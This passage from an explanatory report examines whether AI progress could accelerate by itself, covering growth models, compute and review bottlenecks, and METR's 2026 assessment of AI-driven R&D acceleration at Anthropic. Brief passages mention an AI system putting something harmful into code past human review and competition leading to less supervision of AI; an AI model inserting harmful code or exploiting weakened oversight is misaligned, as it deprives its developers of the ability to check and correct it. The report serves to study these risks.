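- λ (lambda) reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is 0.6, they produce only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them repeat one another's work.
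- β (beta) reflects ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls whenever β is above zero. Jones attributed steady technological growth to a growing population, which kept increasing the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that historical studies of software, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), also find that past discoveries do not accelerate progress without another source of feedback.

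AI could supply that feedback. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. If efficiency gains also make the systems cheaper to run, doubling A doubles the work they can do on the same computers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

**dA/dt = c × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β) = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β**

The constant k combines c and C^λ. The feedback exponent, p, determines the shape of growth. When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A goes to infinity in a finite time.

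The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Ord uses r for what this report calls p, while Eth and Davidson use r for λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but they are otherwise different.

### Two cases

The growth rate is proportional to A^(p − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With λ at 0.6, a modest change in β reverses the result:

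| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| p | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| Length of the eleventh doubling compared with the first | 0.5 | 4 |
| Time for the first ten doublings, if the first takes 1 | 7.5 | 20 |

In the first case, the doubling times add up to a finite total, 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 times the length of the first. If the first doubling took six months, A would become infinite after about seven and a half years. The speed-up is modest at first. The first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take 3.7 years, compared with five years at a steady pace. Each further thousandfold gain would take half as long as the one before.

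In the second case, the first ten doublings take about ten years, and a thousandfold gain in that time would still be enormous. Such a process doesn't stop, although economists often say that it fizzles out.

A better understanding of AI systems could raise either c or p in the equation. If a fixed set of interpretability tools doubled the productivity of AI research, c would double and every doubling of A would take half as long. But p would stay the same, so in the second case each doubling would still take longer than the last. Raising p requires a benefit that keeps growing as the systems improve. Suppose every doubling of efficiency also made the systems 23% more productive as researchers, because better systems understood their own designs better. Then p in the second case would rise from 0.8 to 1.1, so each doubling would take less time than the one before.

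The A in this model measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", since the same computers do more and more work of the same quality. He suggests treating it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent. But even a huge amount of labour may be of little use if its quality is too low. Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

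### Estimates of λ/β

If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, applied this to OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With compute weighted at two thirds and labour at one third, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the efficiency of language models grew about threefold. These figures give a λ/β of about 0.96. Ho and Whitfill thought compute's share could be from 59% to 75%, which puts λ/β between 0.93 and 0.99.

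They also tried a method from earlier studies, which measures research effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. But the uncertainty was very large, and the estimates as a whole fell on both sides of 1.

Both methods have known faults. Language models rely on residual connections, an idea heavily inspired by work on computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the research effort behind these models. OpenAI also benefits from academic research that does not appear in its accounts. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimate. The available data on efficiency give only an average growth rate, not a detailed record over time, and the arrival of reasoning models may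 have increased that rate.

But a larger adjustment lowers the estimates. AI labour is only one input to research. If it cannot fully make up for a shortage of compute for experiments, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction divides every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results on how well labour can replace compute.

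Being slightly above or below the threshold makes little difference at first. With λ at 0.6, the first ten doublings take 10.8 times as long as the first one if λ/β is 0.96, and 9.3 times as long if it is 1.04. The paths diverge sharply only much later, when progress becomes very slow below the threshold and heads for infinity above it. We can therefore predict little about the distant future from an estimate close to 1, but quite a lot about the next few doublings, provided that AI can take over the research and the other inputs don't run short.

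Jones's equation may also fail at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With enough researchers, the equation allows any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### Improvement in rounds

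The standard model treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds, because a better training method helps with research only after someone has used it to train a model. Ord corrects the standard model to account for this delay, and calls the length of a round the generation time.

Suppose A starts at 2 and grows at a rate of A² a year. If the growth is continuous, A becomes infinite after six months. If the gains arrive once a year instead, A goes from 2 to 6, then 42, 1,806 and, after four years, 3,263,442. In this version A is finite at every date, because it is the sum of a finite number of finite gains.

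Infinite growth in finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, therefore requires infinitely many rounds. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ the gains they produce. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- **T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite**, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time.
- **ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite**, so that the gains don't approach a ceiling.

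Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the sum is finite, and gains of only 1/n per round are enough for a singularity.

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

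**2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years**

Computing speed becomes infinite after four years because each generation takes half as long as the one before. Ord points out that real improvements in chips have required more and more labour and capital, that a factory cannot switch to a new kind of chip instantly, and that physics eventually sets a limit. Eth and Davidson considered a similar process in which AI systems keep shortening the time needed to train their successors, but don't suggest this could continue indefinitely.

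A falling doubling time is not enough for a singularity. In the example with yearly rounds, A triples in the first year and grows about 1,800-fold in the fourth, so its doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays at one year. Similarly, monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not show that a singularity was coming. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

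### What Ord expects instead

Generation times in AI range from seconds, for an agent redesigning its scaffold, to months, for better methods for the first stage of training, to possibly decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its scaffold but not its model. Ord therefore expects the quick loops to run out of gains soon if nothing else changes.

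Ord thinks some minimum generation time is likely, and he describes a plausible path in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems do more and more of it, which shortens the generation time. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Each round still improves the systems by about the same percentage, so growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
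4. Improvements become harder to find or reach a ceiling, and growth levels off.

The second phase could look just like the approach to a singularity. Measurements over a limited period cannot distinguish the two, because whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future path. Evidence of how far the generation time can fall would be more useful than extrapolating the curve.

Fast growth is still a concern despite Ord's theorem. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond. But the theorem undermines forecasts that give a date when growth becomes infinite, because they depend on treating the rounds of improvement as if they took no time.

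Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the standard rating scale, Elo. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Some measures can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes on one kind of task becomes infinite once it stops making them, though it may still be bad at other tasks.

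### Adding the links between efficiency and research

The standard model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research labour. Cunningham and colleagues break this assumption into links that researchers could measure separately. They describe each link with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. AI capabilities have a self-sustaining acceleration if

**(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1**

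The return to research effort equals λ/β. In the standard model, the other two elasticities multiply to exactly 1, so the condition reduces to λ/β > 1. The longer condition allows for cases where a model becomes much more capable but contributes little to research, or where more efficient algorithms bring only small gains in capability.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research effort at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had been tripling each year. To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Judging from historical data, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For the next tripling to come just as quickly, those seven points have to triple research effort, which means increasing it by about 15% per point.

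They had no direct measurement of the actual gain, so they estimated it roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. At that rate, tripling efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.9, less than the required factor of 3.

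The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. Engineers' work is also only one input to research, so making it four times as productive would increase total research effort less than fourfold. For both reasons, the true figure was probably below 9%.

The 15% threshold is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on how quickly algorithmic efficiency has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. Keeping their other figures the same, the threshold changes as follows:

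| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the estimated 9% gain would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research inputs may now be growing more than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

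The gain per point also seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain. Their conclusion that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself is a reasonable best guess for that period, but the margin is too small and the inputs too uncertain to rule out such acceleration afterwards.

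The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more compute and data to improve the next model. This adds a second feedback loop, so the combined effect could pass the threshold even if the research loop alone did not. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the research loop, and estimating them would require five more elasticities.

### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

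Only some capabilities feed back into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities narrow, and those that raise output in the wider economy broad. AI systems could become excellent at optimizing algorithms, where tests quickly show whether a change works, while improving slowly at jobs with little good training data. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without a matching acceleration in economic growth. The gap might not last, because a narrow system could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

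Even within AI research, AI systems will probably improve some components much faster than others. Suppose training consists of two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and their compute costs add up:

**1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂**

If each process uses half the resources and AI makes the second ten times as efficient, total resource use falls to 55% of what it was, so overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. Making the second process a thousand times as efficient would only about double overall efficiency. Going further requires improving the first process too. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel had the same limitation.

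A component can also reach its own limit. A kernel that already uses half a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, while some other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. While it lasts, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration may hold, and a developer tracking overall efficiency would see its growth rate rise. To tell whether the rise will continue, the developer would need to know which components AI is improving, how much of the total cost they still account for, and whether AI has begun to speed up work on the other components.

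## Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

AI progress accelerates by itself if gains in research ability outpace the growing difficulty of research. Critics doubt that the gains will be large enough, or expect something else to run short first.

### Doubts about the growth assumption

Good took it for granted that each machine could design a better one. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 50 rounds multiply intelligence by 117. Chalmers acknowledged that the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to only 5% in the next round, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its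 starting point.

He supported the thesis by pointing out that modest differences in design ability among people seem to matter a great deal. Turing, unlike the average person, could design a computer. David Thorstad, another philosopher, replies in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that this comparison covers only a small range near the human level, but the argument needs the thesis to hold over a very long range. He considers the claim of sustained, accelerating growth extraordinary and finds the evidence for it thin.

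Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. His evidence includes a 2020 estimate by Charles Jones and three other economists that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the growth equation, however, the chip industry seems to support acceleration. Research effort doubled about every ten years while chip density doubled about every two, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of density. This gives a λ/β of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If denser chips had done the research, progress would have sped up despite the growing difficulty. But people did the research, and density is not intelligence, so the example doesn't show that AI will accelerate. It does show that diminishing returns count against acceleration only if they are steep enough. Thorstad is right that nobody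 has shown they are shallow enough for AI progress to accelerate, since estimates of λ/β for AI fall on both sides of 1.

François Chollet, who created a widely used neural network library, questioned the idea of intelligence as a single quantity in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that any intelligence is specialized for a particular body and environment, and that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, tools and accumulated knowledge. In his view, a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by those surroundings. He also observed that the number of scientists doubles every 15 to 20 years while science advances at a roughly steady pace.

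The point about surroundings is correct, but AI systems can improve their surroundings too. A laboratory can give thousands of copies of a model the same tools and library of results, so when one copy improves a tool, all of them can use the better version. The comparison with science is weaker, because discoveries have rarely made scientists more capable, whereas a discovery in AI research can improve the AI system that does the next round of research. Whether science has advanced steadily also depends on how progress is measured, as it does for chess programs.

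### Many researchers and too few experiments

AI could supply an enormous amount of research labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough compute for 100 experiments a week, and AI multiplies its labour by ten. If every project takes one researcher and one experiment, the laboratory still finishes 100 projects a week, and nine tenths of its labour is idle. But if the extra researchers can design more informative experiments, or work out some of the results in advance, the laboratory can learn more from the same compute.

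Economists call the inputs complements in the first case and substitutes in the second. They measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. With compute fixed and both inputs equally important, extra labour multiplies total research effort by these amounts:

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
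| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* derives how this changes the growth condition. When σ is above 1, λ/β still has to exceed 1. When σ is exactly 1 and the inputs are equally important, λ/β has to exceed 2. When σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, so an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

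Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the amount of compute per employee changed as the price of compute fell relative to wages. Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers:

- The first version counts raw compute. As compute became cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Buyers behave this way when one input can replace another, and σ comes out at 2.58.
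- The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet its share of spending still rose. Buyers behave this way when they can't do without an input. The estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Neither figure deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu knew of one report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this makes the number of large experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on prices, training compute and staff numbers. The first version is also fragile, because calculating the price of compute differently lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

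The compute bottleneck depends mainly on how much small experiments reveal about large models. If a run that uses a thousandth of the compute is informative enough, a laboratory can do a thousand of them in place of one large run. A fixed advantage of this kind speeds up research without removing the bottleneck. But if AI systems kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, the number of useful experiments would grow without more compute. This is one way a better understanding of models could raise the feedback exponent as well as the speed of research.

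A laboratory can also get past the bottleneck by buying more compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour alone gives 3.5 times the progress, but ten times both gives ten times the progress. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have sped up therefore has a strong incentive to expand its research compute to match. That can keep progress accelerating, but it doesn't count as self-sustaining acceleration.

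Even a moderate bottleneck absorbs much of the benefit of faster researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster labour must become to double the overall pace of AI progress:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
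2. If labour and experiments are equally important, the gain from labour alone is the square root of its speed-up, so labour has to become about four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure rises with time, perhaps to ten.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that a large part of the recent growth in capability had come from better algorithms and not just from more compute. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But McCandlish also described compute as an important foundation for AI research and development. Both can be true, because a training run that uses fairly little compute can depend on many earlier experiments that used a lot in total.

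### Algorithms that work only at scale

Algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) accounts for a gain of about 6,900-fold. The researchers removed well-known innovations from small models and found that these contributed less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other innovations contributed less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining explained gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older architecture, with the transformer, whose advantage increases with compute.

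If training runs stopped growing, part of this progress would stop too. Estimates of λ/β based on past data would then be too high for AI systems working with a fixed amount of compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for an explosion but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. In his invented example, a design is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵, so the growth in compute makes it look 3.6 times better. If the benefit rises smoothly, though, tripling compute adds only about 13%.

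Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data. His reply is also a weaker defense of outside estimates of λ/β, which rely on efficiency trends over many years.

### Amdahl's law

When AI speeds up most of a job, the total time depends increasingly on the rest. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

**1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

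Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work. If it does that part ten times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. If it does that part a hundred times as fast, the whole job goes 9.2 times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time at all, the speedup would only be tenfold, because the other 10% would still take as long as before.

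At Anthropic, human code review has become a new bottleneck as Claude has written more code. Employees with capable AI models also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

But the share of work that people do isn't fixed. If it falls from 10% to 1%, the limit on the overall speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Claude already reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company calculates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so Claude is useful as a second reviewer, but it would have missed the other two thirds, so this result doesn't support making it the only reviewer. Human review also helps people notice when an AI system has put something harmful in the code, so removing it to gain speed would remove a safeguard.

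Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the total work. If people still did 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go 20 times as fast.

Some steps take a fixed time no matter who does them. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) models intelligence as the ability to choose which hypothesis to test next. An agent picks the best hypothesis with probability *b* and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* are productive, so its chance of a productive test is b + (1 − b)r. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis can therefore progress at most ten times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time, however hard the problem is.

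The figure of ten depends on the agent used for comparison. Against an agent that picks the best test 1% of the time, the limit is a hundredfold. Luuk's model also fixes the length of each test, so an agent cannot replace a slow test with a quick one that is nearly as informative. His stronger result is that even an agent that always picks the best test has to wait for it to finish. When each test took 100 times as long in his simulations, that agent needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Such waits constrain chip manufacturing far more than software, and Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work.

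### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 post in the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to make the trend "more linear than exponential".

AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. According to Lambert, the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model that scores better isn't always more useful. When Lambert was a PhD student, many people expected automated searches for architectures and training settings to transform the field, but the searches never changed his job.

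He also doubts that a laboratory can make good use of huge numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people can manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to produce similar solutions. In the growth equation, this would mean that λ, which reflects duplicated effort, falls as the number of agents rises.

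The last source of friction is control over resources. People decide which projects receive compute, and Lambert thinks they are unlikely to let AI models run experiments that cost billions of dollars entirely by themselves.

AI systems may be able to reduce some of this friction. Agents can assign tasks to other agents, though Lambert expects them to run into the same management problem. Competition could also lead a company to give its systems more compute and less supervision.

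The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against Lambert's forecast, but not decisively. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where he expects AI to do well. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

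### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and people and institutions then have to change how they work. They adopt new systems slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which also limits how fast developers can learn from real use.

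These delays affect AI's use in the wider economy much more than research inside an AI company, where the developers are also the users. Anthropic expects that many outside processes would stay slow even if AI research were fully automated, since greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. AI research could therefore accelerate rapidly while change elsewhere remains slow, at least for a while.

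In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the scope of their view in an essay co-written with contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until developers built a strong form of general AI, but that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They therefore disagree mainly about whether and when strong general AI will arrive.

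### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss these questions and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

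Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but 16 cited technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between thinking of research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard.

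Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. They said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong. Academics more often thought automating AI research would take new conceptual breakthroughs, and they pointed to the field's decades of broken promises. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

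Either group could be biased. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, which have to impress investors, while academics may lose standing by taking the idea seriously. The sample was small and far from random, and Field and colleagues don't present it as a measure of consensus. The interviews took place before the coding agents of 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

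### Which objections deny, cap or delay acceleration

Steep diminishing returns would rule out self-sustaining acceleration. If research gets harder more quickly than AI systems get better at it, even full automation gives only a burst of progress that gradually slows. Chollet expects something like this, while Thorstad mainly argues that nobody has given good reason to expect otherwise.

Other objections imply a cap on the speed-up. If labour and compute are complements and compute is fixed, research effort can rise only to a ceiling, and progress then slows again as research gets harder. Amdahl's law also limits the speed-up for as long as some share of the work stays slow, and a minimum generation time has a similar effect. The cap can still be very high. If people keep 5% of the work, the limit is a 20-fold speed-up, at which ten years of research would take six months.

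Code review, managing agents and buying more compute only delay progress, because companies can change all three and have strong reasons to do so. Scale-dependent algorithms could also delay progress until larger training runs become affordable. Lambert himself expects the period of lossy self-improvement to last "a few years".

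## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

An AI company can count the code its models write, or ask its researchers how much faster they work with AI. Neither measures how quickly the models themselves are improving, which is what matters for recursive self-improvement. METR tried to measure this rate during its 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. Lorica points out that METR did not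 have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

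Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

The result also depends on whether the analysis includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview and progress at the old pace otherwise. Scores for internal models, which outsiders can't test, fit a lasting change of pace better, and adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

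METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI added 0.8 times the old rate, and that without AI the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, the same share means that AI added about 0.3 times the old rate. METR thought other factors had probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

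Anthropic redacted key evidence, including the reasoning behind the 80%. METR says the terms allowed the company to remove any non-public information. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not settle the matter.

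Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic claimed slightly less speedup in public than in private. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that document.

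The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show exactly when a company passes 2, so a rule that depends on that moment gives the company a lot of discretion.

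### What Anthropic's own figures measure

Anthropic published several much larger numbers in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 80% | Share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026 that Claude wrote |
| 8 times | Code added per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 |
| 4 times | Research staff's median estimate of their own output with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI |
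| 52 times | Speed-up that Mythos Preview achieved on code that trains a small model |

The 80% share does not measure speed. An engineer who let Claude write most of the code, then used all the time saved to correct it, would be no faster than before.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, finds that standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output, if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with him. His assumption about quality matters because if code took twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase would be only fourfold.

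Coding is also only part of research. If coding used to take 40% of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long, the researcher finishes the same work about 1.5 times as fast. The benefit can be greater if researchers switch to projects that need a lot of code, but some of the new code is for work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic did not save four years, because it would be unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for that long.

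The fourfold estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees. The poll covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoids counting extra, less valuable work. Anthropic still expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Redwood considers this very unlikely.

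People may also confuse speed with value. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI tools had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These are medians of self-reports, and METR gives reasons to suspect that even the lower figures are too high. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

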